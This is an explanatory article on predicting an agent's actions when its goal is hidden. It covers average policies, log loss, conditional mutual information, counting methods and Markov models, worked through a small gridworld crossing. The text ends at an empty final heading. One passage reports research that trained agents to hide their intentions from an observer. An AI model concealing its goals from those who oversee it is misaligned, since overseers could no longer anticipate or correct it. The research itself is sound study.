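# Predicting an agent's actions when its goal is hidden

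## The prediction problem

In action prediction with a hidden goal, a forecaster must predict what an agent will do after seeing its situation but not what it is trying to achieve. Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and cognitive science study versions of this problem under names such as motion prediction, goal recognition and theory of mind (the attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions to others).

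Suppose someone is walking down an office corridor towards a junction, with the lifts to the left and the canteen to the right, and a colleague behind them has to predict which way they will turn. Knowing the building and seeing where the walker is may not be enough, because people going to lunch and people going home use the same corridor. What the walker did at the same time yesterday, or where they are looking now, could also help. In *Will You Take This Turn?*, researchers trained classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) to predict a pedestrian's turn in advance from their eye movements, whether they knew the area, and the number and arrangement of streets at the junction.

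Machines that move among people need forecasts like this. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) lists service robots, self-driving vehicles and surveillance systems as the main users, and notes that vehicles can do more harm because they are heavier and faster. According to *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), it is more important that people can tell where a robot is heading in hallways, because the walls constrain everybody's movement.

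Software assistants also need to predict what people will do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, labelled more than 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people and trained a model to predict each person's next actions. Another language model scored the predicted sequences from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did, and about 17% scored at least 0.5. A score of 0.5 is a loose match. In one sample comparison, a sequence that scored 0.52 correctly predicts that the person would watch cricket and check experiment charts, but several of its eight steps are wrong.

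People who oversee AI agents also need to predict what those agents will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that might run a red light to save time, where a forecast would give someone a chance to intervene. Oversight used to mean checking a single output, such as a risk score, but AI agents built on language models carry out many steps with no person directly involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives this as one reason overseeing them has become harder.

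### Agents, states and policies

The *agent* is the person, robot, animal or program whose actions are to be predicted. The *observer* is the person or system that predicts those actions without knowing the agent's goal. A *state* is the situation the observer can see at one moment, such as a floor plan and a person's position on it, but not what that person is thinking. An *action* is a single move, such as one step forward. The *history* is the states and actions the observer has seen before the present moment, in the current episode (one run from start to finish) or in earlier ones.

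A *goal* is what the agent is trying to bring about. In most of the examples, it is a place to reach. More generally, it is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more.

The standard mathematical framework for this problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action. "Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. An MDP also has a reward function, and usually a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

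*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) treats the reward as part of the agent, whereas textbooks treat it as part of the Markov decision process (MDP). The paper's approach suits the prediction problem much better because two agents can then be in the same grid, with the same walls and objects, and want different things. The observer sees every state and action, but has no access to the agents' reward functions or policies, or to labels identifying the agents.

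A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. With s for the state, a for the action and g for the goal, the policy of an agent that has a particular goal is

π(a | s, g) = P(a | s, g)

which reads "the probability of action a, given state s and goal g". If s is the corridor junction and g is the lifts, π(left | s, g) might be 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 for wrong turns and second thoughts.

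An agent's next action can be uncertain even when its goal is known. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, studied a robot cooking alongside a person, where the ingredients for an omelette can be gathered in several sensible orders. They therefore gave each goal a bank of policies and let each policy depend on the history as well as the state. When the goal g is hidden, the observer has an earlier problem, because it cannot look up the right policy without knowing g.

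Much of the research takes place in *gridworlds*, small worlds of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes them as a common setting for theory-of-mind experiments. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose them because they are simple and easy to control. Their agents could move up, down, left or right, or stay put, among walls and objects that the researchers placed at random. The actions available to an agent affect what an observer can infer from its position. In the gridworld of *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), an agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay. A snapshot therefore shows which way the agent is facing as well as which cell it is in, and its direction gives a clue to where it has been and where it may be going.

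### Action, destination or path

An observer in the corridor could try to predict the walker's next action, destination, or whole path. These are different tasks, and doing well on one can be weak evidence of doing well on another.

An observer predicting the walker's next action could always guess "straight on" in the corridor and toss a coin at the junction. If the walker takes nine steps along the corridor and then turns, this observer will be right on 95% of the ten moves, on average. Nearly all of that score comes from steps that anybody could have predicted. The informative moments are what Ghose and colleagues call critical decision points, states in which people with different goals would do different things next.

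Predicting the destination is called goal recognition. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe two drones flying towards adjacent buildings. The drones could be surveying the area together, running separate errands or coordinating an attack, and the observer has to infer which from their movements alone. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, by Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), a simulated pedestrian is walking to one of 24 places and the observer has to predict which. A random guess is right about 4% of the time, so even an accuracy that looks modest can be much better than chance.

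Rudenko and colleagues define a path as a sequence of positions, and a trajectory as a path with timing. The full path is the hardest target to predict because it includes both the next move and the destination. Chung and colleagues tested prediction of part of the path. Their predictors had to name the next five actions of an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and earned credit only if all five were right. A predictor that got each action right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 59% (0.9⁵).

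A predictor can forecast features of a path without predicting every step. Chung and colleagues also had their predictors say whether the agent would stand on a particular tile within five steps. Rabinowitz and colleagues' system predicted the agent's next action, which object it would eventually consume, and how often it would visit each state, with earlier visits weighted more heavily than later ones.

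### Two scores

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the answer given the highest probability is correct. Suppose four people come down the corridor and turn left, left, right and left. An observer who gives "left" a probability of 0.75 each time has "left" as the top answer in all four cases and is correct in three, so the top-1 accuracy is 75%.

A second observer who gives "left" a probability of 0.99 every time also has a top-1 accuracy of 75%, but the two observers' forecasts have very different implications for someone deciding whether to step into the walker's way. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that top-1 accuracy does not distinguish between two forecasts that fall on the same side of the threshold, and neither does its complement, the zero–one loss, which is the share of wrong answers.

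*Log loss* can. For each case, take the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, take its logarithm to base 2, and reverse the sign; then average over the cases:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ pᵢ

where N is the number of cases and pᵢ is the probability given to the actual outcome in case i. The unit is the bit, and lower is better. The cautious observer gave 0.75 to what happened in three cases and 0.25 in the fourth, so the log loss is (0.415 + 0.415 + 2 + 0.415) / 4, or 0.81 bits. The confident observer pays almost nothing for the three left turns, about 0.014 bits each, and 6.64 bits for the single right turn. That averages 1.67 bits. A coin-tosser who gave both directions 0.5 would have scored exactly 1 bit, so on this evidence the confident observer is worse than someone who knows nothing about the walkers at all.

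I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, according to *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011). Its main attraction is that it is *strictly proper*: on average, a forecaster gets the best possible score only by stating the true probabilities, so there is nothing to gain from exaggerating or from hedging. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that log loss is also a frequent training target for neural networks, often under the name cross-entropy. (Results worked out with natural logarithms need multiplying by about 1.44 to turn them into bits.)

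The drawback appears in the example, where one of the four walkers accounts for nearly all of the confident observer's loss. At the extreme, a predictor that gives zero probability to an event that then happens has infinite log loss, however good its other forecasts were. Researchers often guard against this by hand. Thomas and colleagues, who use logarithms of action probabilities to rank possible goals, put a small positive floor under every probability so that one seemingly impossible action counts heavily against a goal without ruling it out.

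### The crossing example

A very small gridworld can illustrate most of the issues. Its four arms, each three cells long, meet at one central cell. In the plan below, N, E, S and W mark the outer ends of the arms, C the centre, o the other open cells, and # the walls.

```
# # # N # # #
# # # o # # #
# # # o # # #
W o o C o o E
# # # o # # #
# # # o # # #
# # # S # # #
```

The grid has 13 open cells, made up of a centre cell and four arms of three cells each, which run north, south, east and west. An agent enters at the outer end of one arm, and its goal is the outer end of another. All twelve pairs of entrance and goal are equally likely. The agent can move one step north, south, east or west, and a step always succeeds unless a wall blocks it. The agent takes the shortest route to its goal, with three moves to the centre and three moves out. For example, an agent going from W to N moves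 east three times and then north three times. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, after six moves.

The observer knows the plan and all of these rules, and sees which cell the agent is in, but does not know the goal. The state is only the agent's cell. The agent has no front or back, so the observer can tell which direction it came from only by having watched it move.

Unlike real pedestrians, this agent never dawdles, turns round or changes its mind. Some assumption of this sort is normal. Rudenko and colleagues assume that agents are goal-directed and close to optimal, and say that prediction would otherwise be much harder or even ill-posed. The assumption can also mislead. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the agent takes the best route according to a private map of costs, and an observer who cannot see that map may well think the route is poor.

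### Five views of what to track

Researchers differ over what an observer should keep track of. The simplest proposal is to count what the agent has done before and expect the same proportions again. Another is to track the agent's goal by giving each possible goal a probability, revising the probabilities after each move, and predicting the actions that would serve the likelier goals. A third approach also tracks the agent's beliefs, because a person who wrongly thinks the canteen is closed will not go there, however hungry. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead trained a neural network on the histories of many agents, letting it learn which patterns help predict a new one. If the agent is a program, the observer may be able to read its plans or other internal computation, an approach Chung and colleagues tested.

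Rudenko and colleagues' survey also covers methods that use the laws of mechanics to project an agent's current motion forward. These methods make sense for cars but not for gridworlds, where agents have no momentum.

These views overlap in practice. Doering and colleagues trained a neural network on many simulated pedestrians, but gave it separate outputs for what a pedestrian wants and what they believe. They compared it with a simple count of past visits and with a calculation that infers the goal from the path so far.

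## Why the same state can lead to different actions

An agent halfway along the north arm of the crossing will move either north or south. If it came in at the north end, it is heading for the centre and will go south. If the north end is its goal, it will go north. The observer sees the same cell in both cases.

### The average policy

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal has to average the policies π(a | s, g) over the goals the agent might have:

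p(a | s) = Σ_g p(g | s) × π(a | s, g)

Here Σ_g is a sum over all goals, and p(g | s) is the probability that an agent in state s has goal g. The distribution p(a | s) is the *average policy*, the mix of actions that agents take in state s. These are the true probabilities for an observer who knows only the state, so forecasting them gives that observer the lowest average log loss. To get the highest top-1 accuracy, that observer should predict the action with the highest p(a | s).

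The weights in the sum are easy to get wrong. It is tempting to use the prior p(g), the share of all agents that have goal g, which in the crossing is a quarter for each of the four ends. But agents with different goals turn up in different places. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes the correction:

p(g | s) = p(g) × p(s | g) / p(s)

where p(s | g) is the share of their moves that agents with goal g make from state s, and p(s) is the same share for all agents together. Take the middle cell of the north arm. Every agent bound for the north end makes one of its six moves from there, so p(s | north) = 1/6. Of the agents bound for the east end, only the third that entered from the north ever pass through, so p(s | east) = 1/18, and the same goes for south and west. Averaging over the four goals gives p(s) = 1/12, and therefore p(north | s) = (1/4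 × 1/6) / (1/12) = 1/2. Half of the agents in this cell are heading for the north end, though only a quarter of all agents want to go there.

The average policy in the cell is therefore half north and half south. Using the prior weights would give a quarter north and three quarters south, and an observer who made that forecast would have an average log loss of 1.21 bits per move from the cell instead of 1. The mistake would appear only in the log loss, because "south" is right half the time and their accuracy would still be 50%.

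A theorem in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) supports weighting each agent's policy in a state by how often that agent is there. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) covers any way of behaving, including a mixed population whose members each follow their own policy. It counts how often the population visits each state and takes each action there. A single memoryless policy that chooses each action as often as the population does in that state reproduces these counts exactly. In the crossing, that policy is the average policy.

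The match covers the counts but not the paths. Imagine a walker in the crossing that draws every move from the average policy and stops when it steps onto any outer end. It takes six moves on average, just as the real agents do, and visits each cell as often. But half of these walkers turn round after one step and leave where they came in, and only 3 in 64 complete a journey that a real agent would make. The average policy is a good guide to the next move and a poor guide to the route. (In practice, observers rarely know it and have to estimate it from past moves.)

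### What the missing goal costs

The *entropy* of an action is the average log loss of a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. Write H(A | S) for its value when the forecaster knows only the state, and H(A | S, G) when they know the goal as well. The difference is the *conditional mutual information* between action and goal, given the state:

I(A;G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G)

This is exactly the log loss caused by not knowing the goal, in bits per move. Written out in full, it is

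I(A;G | S) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_g p(g | s) Σ_a π(a | s, g) log₂ [π(a | s, g) / p(a | s)]

The innermost sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the policy for one goal is from the average policy.

I(A;G | S) excludes any uncertainty about the action that remains when the observer knows the goal. Suppose half the walkers at the office junction want the lifts and turn left 95% of the time, while the other half want the canteen and turn right 95% of the time. Given only the state, left and right are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing each walker's goal would reduce it to 0.29 bits, which remain because walkers sometimes take a wrong turn or change their minds. The hidden goal therefore accounts for 0.71 bits.

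The idea appeared earlier in work on how agents learn. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (Van Dijk and Polani, 2011) defined the information about its goal that an agent needs in each state to choose the right action, and looked for the states where the agent has to consider something new. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to earn reward while depending on their goals as little as possible. It uses the term *decision states* for states where such an agent still departs from its default behaviour.

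Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used the same quantity to train agents that somebody else is watching. One agent, Alice, knows the goal, and another, Bob, has to infer it from what she does. Alice trains alone, to maximise

expected reward + β × I(A;G | S)

A positive β encourages Alice to show her goal, and a negative β encourages her to hide it. The researchers tried this in a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the two top corners. With a positive β, Alice signalled the goal with her first move, usually by going left or right. With a negative β, she went straight up for as long as she could without lengthening her route.

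Strouse and colleagues use a second measure, I(S;G), for observers who see positions but not actions. It is the information that the state alone carries about the goal. In the crossing, this is only 0.21 bits on average, out of the 2 bits needed to pick one goal from four. Seeing the agent's next move adds 1 bit, which is the value of I(A;G | S) there.

Strouse and colleagues call the average policy the "base policy", and Goyal and colleagues call it the "default policy". Both formulas weight the goals by the prior, which is correct only where agents reach the state equally often under every goal. In other states, the average divergence from the prior-weighted policy overstates the information. In the crossing, it comes to 1.14 bits per move instead of 1, even excluding agents that have already arrived.

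An example from Goyal and colleagues shows why it matters how goals are weighted. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, and its goal is at one end of the bar. They say that the junction is the only decision state. This is correct if goals are weighted by p(g | s), because every agent in the left half of the bar is going left, so knowing its goal doesn't help predict its action. Using the prior p(g) instead would give half the weight to agents whose goal is on the right, which never enter the left half. If such an agent would turn back when placed there, every cell along the bar would look like a decision state too.

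### The crossing solved

Each episode in the crossing has six moves: one from the entrance, two more on the way in, one from the centre, and two on the way out. The table gives the best possible top-1 accuracy and log loss for observers with different knowledge.

| The observer knows | At the entrance (1 move) | Elsewhere in the arms (4 moves) | At the centre (1 move) | Average per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
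| The cell | 100%, 0 bits | 50%, 1 bit | 25%, 2 bits | 54.2%, 1 bit |
| The cell and the last move | 100%, 0 bits | 100%, 0 bits | 33.3%, 1.585 bits | 88.9%, 0.264 bits |
| The cell and the goal | 100%, 0 bits | 100%, 0 bits | 100%, 0 bits | 100%, 0 bits |

An episode ends when the agent reaches an outer end, so an agent about to move from an outer end must have just entered there and will go inward. In the rest of the arms, half the agents are moving inward and half outward. At the centre, all four directions are equally likely to an observer who sees only the cell. The average accuracy is therefore (1 + 4 × 0.5 + 0.25) / 6, or 54.2%, and the average log loss is (0 + 4 × 1 + 2) / 6, or 1 bit.

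An observer who knows the agent's last move can predict every move in the arms, because an agent in the crossing never turns back. At the centre, the last move rules out the arm the agent came from and leaves three directions. The observer is then right a third of the time, and its loss is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Remembering the rest of the episode wouldn't improve these predictions.

Over a whole episode, the observer who sees only the cell loses 6 bits. This is more than the total uncertainty about the goal, which is 1.585 bits because the entrance leaves only three possible goals. An observer who remembers the last move loses exactly those 1.585 bits, all at the centre. The other 4.4 bits come from forgetting which way the agent was walking. So although I(A;G | S) measures the loss from not knowing the goal, an observer here can avoid nearly three quarters of that loss without learning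 which goal the agent has.

An observer can use an agent's history in two ways. *Short memory* covers the last few moves and gives the direction of travel. *Long memory* covers earlier episodes and gives evidence of what this particular agent wants. If the agent keeps the same goal in every episode and the observer watched it go from the west end to the north end yesterday, the observer knows that it will turn north at the centre when it enters from the east today. That turn is the only move the observer could not predict from short memory alone. The observer also no longer needs the agent's last move, because the cell and the goal together determine every step. If the agent picks a new goal at random each time, however, yesterday's episode does not help the observer predict today's moves.

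A richer description of the state can replace short memory. If agents in the crossing had a visible front, an observer would predict their actions with 88.9% accuracy from a single snapshot. Some of the apparent value of history therefore comes from the state leaving out something the observer could have seen. Long memory is harder to replace, because an agent at the centre of this grid looks the same whichever end is its goal.

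### When the state is enough

Knowing the goal does not help predict the action in a state if all the agents who pass through it follow the same policy there. This can happen either because every goal requires the same move, as at the entrance to the crossing or partway down a corridor, or because only agents with one particular goal reach that state, as in the bar of the T-shaped maze.

Whether history helps therefore depends on the traffic as well as the layout. Suppose every agent entered the crossing from the south, with the other three ends equally likely as goals. Agents in the south arm would all be heading for the centre, and agents in the other arms would all be heading outward. An observer who saw only the cell would score 88.9% and 0.264 bits. Remembering the last move would not improve either score, even though the grid and the agents' policies are the same as before.

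Ghose and colleagues give a formal test for the opposite case, the states where the next action says most about the goal. For each pair of goals, they measure how far apart the two policies are in state s after history H, and add up the results:

M(s, H) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i, π_j)

D can be any symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. Because π_i averages over the different ways of pursuing goal i, two ways of pursuing the same goal can differ without making a state critical. If D is 1 when two policies give different moves and 0 when they give the same move, M is 6 at the centre of the crossing, where the moves differ for all six pairs of goals. M is 3 in the arms, where one goal requires moving outward and the other three require moving inward.

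The score ignores how likely each goal is so that it doesn't depend on what the robot currently believes. This makes it simpler to compute than I(A;G | S), but it has the same weakness as prior weights. A cell that only one goal leads to can get a high score because of agents with other goals, which are never there.

Ghose and colleagues' robot tries to bring people to these points instead of waiting for people to reach them. In a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if neither partner wasted any. A robot that used the history to score states added 0.70 steps, while one that scored each state without its history added 9.46. In trials with a real robot arm, the version without history fetched combinations such as a glass and a mixing spoon, which no recipe uses together. These results are good evidence that history helps a robot choose its own actions, but only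 indirect evidence of how much history improves predictions of what the person will do.

The same method worked with much less history in a game of hide-and-seek, where the seeker often couldn't see the hider. The researchers computed the critical points in advance from the map and the hider's possible routes. One of the four simulated maps had four hallways leading off a single crossroad, much like the crossing. On all four maps, a seeker that drove the hider towards critical points caught it sooner than seekers that searched at random or simply closed in.

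### How much history prediction needs

Watching an agent to the end of an episode can reveal its goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines *goal revelation* as I(G;ξ | s), the information about the goal in the trajectory ξ that follows from state s. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal. When s is an entrance to the crossing, it is 1.585 bits, the same as the total loss of the observer who remembers the last move. The two figures agree because the bits lost over an episode through not knowing the goal equal the bits learned about it, provided that the observer remembers everything and the environment responds to actions in the same way whatever the goal.

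Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an exact formula that separates two ways a trajectory can leave a goal hidden. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, which they call aliasing, or different behaviours may lead to trajectories that look alike, which they call ambiguity. If a hundred goals produce only two behaviours, watching the agent for any length of time can reveal at most 1 bit about its goal.

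They measured both effects in 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions, five possible goals and a noisy outcome. Identifying one goal out of five takes 2.32 bits. An observer who saw only the outcome learned 0.50 bits on average, missing 1.69 because of ambiguity and 0.14 because of aliasing. An observer who saw the chosen action would have missed only the 0.14 bits due to aliasing.

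Aliasing does no harm to an observer who only wants to predict actions. If fifty goals lead to the same behaviour, the observer does not need to know which one the agent has. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, apply the same reasoning to histories. They treat two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the agent's future actions, whatever the agent observes from then on. The observer needs to remember only which group of equivalent histories a history belongs to. This is the least it can remember and still predict as well as an observer who remembers everything.

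In the crossing, agents that came from the east, south and west belong to different groups until they reach the centre, because each can still turn into an arm that another cannot. Once they have all turned north, they belong to the same group, because each will make the same two moves. If agents keep their goals between episodes, an observer who has seen an agent finish at the north end can instead group it with every other agent known to want the north end, regardless of where it came from.

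An agent can be much simpler to predict than the world it lives in. Baltieri and colleagues describe a world with a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again, another leaves it alone, and an unreliable reading of the coin follows each action. Predicting the readings for every possible sequence of actions requires sorting histories into infinitely many groups, because a long run without a new toss keeps adding evidence about the coin. But if the agent is a simple controller that never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, three memory states are enough to predict its actions. The method assumes that the observer already knows the probabilities of future actions after every history, so it gives the minimum an observer must remember but not a way to learn it from limited data.

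## Counting what agents have done before

The simplest way to learn from limited data is to count. If 70 of the last 100 people to reach the office junction turned left, an observer can give the next person a 70% chance of turning left, without any theory of what people want or how they decide. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) gives fictitious play as the classic example. In this 1951 procedure, each player of a repeated game expects the other to choose actions in the same proportions as before.

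Counting also gets the weights in the average policy right automatically, because an agent adds to a cell's count only when it moves from that cell. If the layout and the mix of agents stay the same, the observed proportions converge on the average policy, and they can do so quickly. At the centre of the crossing, where an observer who sees only the cell cannot do better than 2 bits, a count of 100 journeys would score about 2.02 bits on average.

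### From counts to probabilities

The observer keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, and adds 1 to the matching entry whenever an agent moves. To predict what an agent will do in state s, the observer looks up the row for s and calculates, for each action a,

P(a | s) = (n_a + α) / (n + Kα)

Here n_a is the number of times agents have taken action a in that state, n is the total for the row, and K is the number of possible actions. The observer chooses α, a positive number, in advance. This adjustment, called *smoothing*, treats each action as if the observer had seen it α more times than it has. Without it, any action that had never occurred in a state would get a probability of zero, and the log loss would be infinite if an agent then took that action.

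Suppose there are four possible actions and the observer has seen five moves from a cell, all north. With α = 1, north gets 6/9, or 67%, and each of the other directions gets 11%. With α = 0.1, north gets 94% and the others about 2% each.

Recording an observation takes one addition, and computing a probability takes one division. Krumm (2008), in *A Markov Model for Driver Turn Prediction*, judged such a table simple enough to train and run on a car's navigation computer.

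In a state that no agent has visited, n and every n_a are zero, so the formula gives each action a probability of 1/K. A step into a wall is then predicted to be as likely as a step down an open corridor. One remedy is to use counts from similar states. In simulated robot soccer, for example, a predictor can look for past moments when the ball and the players were in roughly the same positions. But someone has to decide what makes two states similar, which requires some of the theory that counting was supposed to avoid.

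### Agents for which counting is optimal

Rabinowitz and colleagues created agents for which no predictor can do better than one that counts past actions. Each agent chose among five possible actions with its own fixed probabilities, which were the same in every cell of every 11×11 grid, whatever the walls and objects. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter, also written α, controls how uneven they are. An agent drawn with α = 0.01 for each action does the same thing nearly every time, while most agents drawn with α = 3 mix their actions. The observer, a neural network, was given up to ten single moves by an agent, each in a different grid, and had to predict the agent's first move in a new grid.

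The best possible forecast here comes from the smoothing formula, using the α that generated the agents and counting each agent's actions across all cells. The order and location of the moves don't matter. Before seeing the agent move, the observer should give each action a probability of 20%. If the agent then goes left once, the probability of left rises to 1.01/1.05, or 96%, when α is 0.01, but only to 4/16, or 25%, when α is 3. After five moves, all to the left, the probabilities are 99% and 40%, respectively.

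The same evidence leads to such different forecasts because α sets the weight of the prior. With five actions and α = 3, the prior counts as much as 15 imaginary sightings, so a single real one hardly matters. With α = 0.01, the prior counts as only a twentieth of a sighting. The right value depends on the population, and an observer can learn it only from other agents.

Using the wrong value of α can make forecasts much worse. Suppose an observer has seen one move by an agent from the α = 3 population but forecasts with α = 0.01. The average log loss on the next move is then 5.05 bits, compared with 2.31 for the correct α and 2.32 for giving all five actions equal probability. Using α = 3 for an agent from the α = 0.01 population raises the loss by less, from 0.31 bits to 2.02. Top-1 accuracy would not reveal either mistake, because both values of α make the action already seen the most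 likely.

When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on one population and tested it on another, its forecasts got worse, as the calculation predicts. They also trained a network on a mixture of both populations, for which no single α is right, and it learned to adjust its forecasts to the mixture. If half the agents come from each population, an agent's first move gives no information about which one it comes from, but its second move does. The probability that the agent comes from the α = 0.01 population rises from 50% to 79% if it repeats its first move, and falls to about 5% if it doesn't.

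A prior can give some actions a higher probability than others. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes a poker program that initially assumes its opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, one that a player cannot improve on while the other player's strategy stays the same. The program then shifts its forecasts towards what the opponent does.

### Action priors

An observer can learn a different prior for each state by watching agents pursue many goals in the same place. Rosman and Ramamoorthy call this an *action prior* in *Giving Advice to Agents with Hidden Goals*. For each state, they count how many known policies use each action there. The observer doesn't need to know which goal each policy was for. Each action also has a starting count, which plays the same role as α and should be larger if the observer has seen only a few of the possible tasks.

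Counting policies can give different forecasts from counting moves. If each goal contributes one complete policy, every goal counts equally in every cell, even if agents with that goal rarely pass through the cell. In the crossing, this gives the same poor forecasts as weighting the goals by the prior p(g). Counting one action for each move made during a journey would avoid this error, because each goal would then count only in the cells its agents cross.

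The error matters less for these researchers' purposes. *Learning Domain Abstractions for Long Lived Robots* (Rosman, 2014) used action priors to speed up reinforcement learning. An agent learning to reach a new goal usually explores by trying actions at random, many of which lead into walls. Rosman's agents drew their exploratory actions from the action prior instead. In a 23×23 maze, agents with counts from ten earlier tasks earned positive returns from the start, unlike agents that explored at random. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021) applied the same idea to robots.

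Rosman and Ramamoorthy used the counts to help agents that seemed lost. Their system compared two explanations of an agent's recent moves, that it was following the action prior or moving at random. If the agent's expected behaviour was far enough from the prior, the system offered advice, and the agent then drew its next move from the prior. They tested the system in a 30×30 maze with eight possible goals, without giving it the agent's goal.

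Each type of agent attempted 20 tasks of up to 5,000 steps, and advice helped every type that wasn't already following an optimal route. With advice, an agent moving at random reached its goal in 18 tasks, up from one. An agent that always turned left went from three to 15, and one that headed straight for its goal, ignoring walls, went from two to 16. These improvements are too large to be luck, but with so few tasks, the differences between the advised agents mean little.

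This is good evidence that counts over many goals can capture which moves are useful in a building, but weak evidence that they predict what a particular agent will do, which the experiment didn't measure. Walkers in the crossing that draw every move from the average policy rarely complete a journey that a real agent would make, whereas the lost agents had thousands of steps to wander.

Counts stored by cell can mislead when the walls move, so Rosman also tried storing them by what surrounds the agent. In a simulated factory, the best of four descriptions covered the agent's own cell, the four cells next to it, and whether it still had parts to collect or assemble. Adding the four diagonal cells made the results worse because it increased the number of possible descriptions from 3,072 to 786,432, and 80 training policies were too few to fill the table.

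### Four counts that are easy to confuse

"How often agents did this before" can mean several things. The table compares four counts in the crossing, assuming that every agent keeps the same goal across episodes and that the observer has unlimited data.

| What the observer counts | What the count estimates | Score on the next move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions in each state, over all agents | The average policy | 54.2%, 1 bit |
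| Each agent's actions, over all states | That agent's general habits | 66.7%, 1.25 bits |
| Actions after each combination of state and last move, over all agents | The average policy for agents that arrived in the same way | 88.9%, 0.26 bits |
| Each agent's destinations | Where that agent usually ends up | None without a way to turn a destination into moves |

Counting each agent's actions over all states is the optimal method for Rabinowitz and colleagues' random agents. In the crossing, an agent that always goes to the north end makes two thirds of its moves north, so an observer who always predicts "north" for it is right more often than one who sees only the cell. But counting gives a worse log loss, because it doesn't account for the walls and assigns each move east or west a probability of only one sixth, even in an arm where no other move is possible.

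A count of someone's past destinations may show that they go to the canteen on four days out of five, but an observer can't use it to predict their next step without also knowing the way to the canteen.

Counts from different agents can be combined. Krumm kept a separate table for each driver, with a row for each sequence of recent road segments. Pooling all 100 drivers' trips made it easier to find a matching sequence. It reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because the drivers had few roads in common.

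### Longer contexts and larger tables

A *Markov model of order k* predicts the next step from the last k states, including the current one. An order-one model uses only the current state, and an order-zero model always predicts the step that is most common overall. In the crossing, going from order one to order two greatly improves predictions because the last two states show the agent's last move.

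Krumm found a similar jump with real drivers, who each provided about 12 days of data. Accuracy rose sharply when the model used the last two road segments instead of one, since it takes two to show which way the car is heading. With the last ten segments, the model predicted the next one correctly about 90% of the time. Someone who knew the car's direction and guessed at random would be right about half the time.

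Longer sequences gave more accurate predictions but were harder to find in a driver's records, so Krumm suggests using the longest one that has a match. Some of the gain may come from the choice of cases, because a ten-segment match exists only where the driver has followed the same stretch of road before, and habitual trips are probably easier to predict.

The difficulty with longer contexts is the size of the table. If each of n past observations can take m values, there can be up to mⁿ rows. In a gridworld the number is smaller, because an agent can only move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. An 11×11 grid with five actions has at most 121 × 5^(k−1) contexts of order k:

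| Order k | Possible contexts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 121 |
| 2 | 605 |
| 3 | 3,025 |
| 5 | 75,625 |
| 10 | 236,328,125 |

In a million observed moves, each first-order context would appear more than 8,000 times on average, but more than 99% of the possible tenth-order contexts would never appear.

Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns*, modelled a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Every player had a target, but the models did not use it. The data included almost 11 million page visits, but the 360,417 different pages form about 130 billion possible pairs. Tests that penalise a model for its size favoured order zero, which ignores the page the player is on. Singer and colleagues suggest that this result comes from sparse data, since players can only follow links on their current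 page and so their next page does depend on it. When they replaced the pages with 25 broad topics, the same tests favoured order two, which uses the current topic and the one before it.

The best order therefore depends on both the agents and the amount of data. *NLPMM* (2020) reports that a model predicting people's next location improved clearly from order one to order two, peaked at order three and did not change further up to order six.

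Some methods choose the context automatically. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes one that keeps counts for many combinations of recent events and uses whichever gives the most certain prediction. Without smoothing, the prediction from a context seen only once always looks perfectly certain, so small samples need care. Another method uses the shortest context whose predictions are close to those of the longest.

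Counts can also go out of date if an agent changes its goal. One remedy is to give recent observations more weight, as Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) did in a gridworld observer modelled on human memory.

### What more data cannot fix

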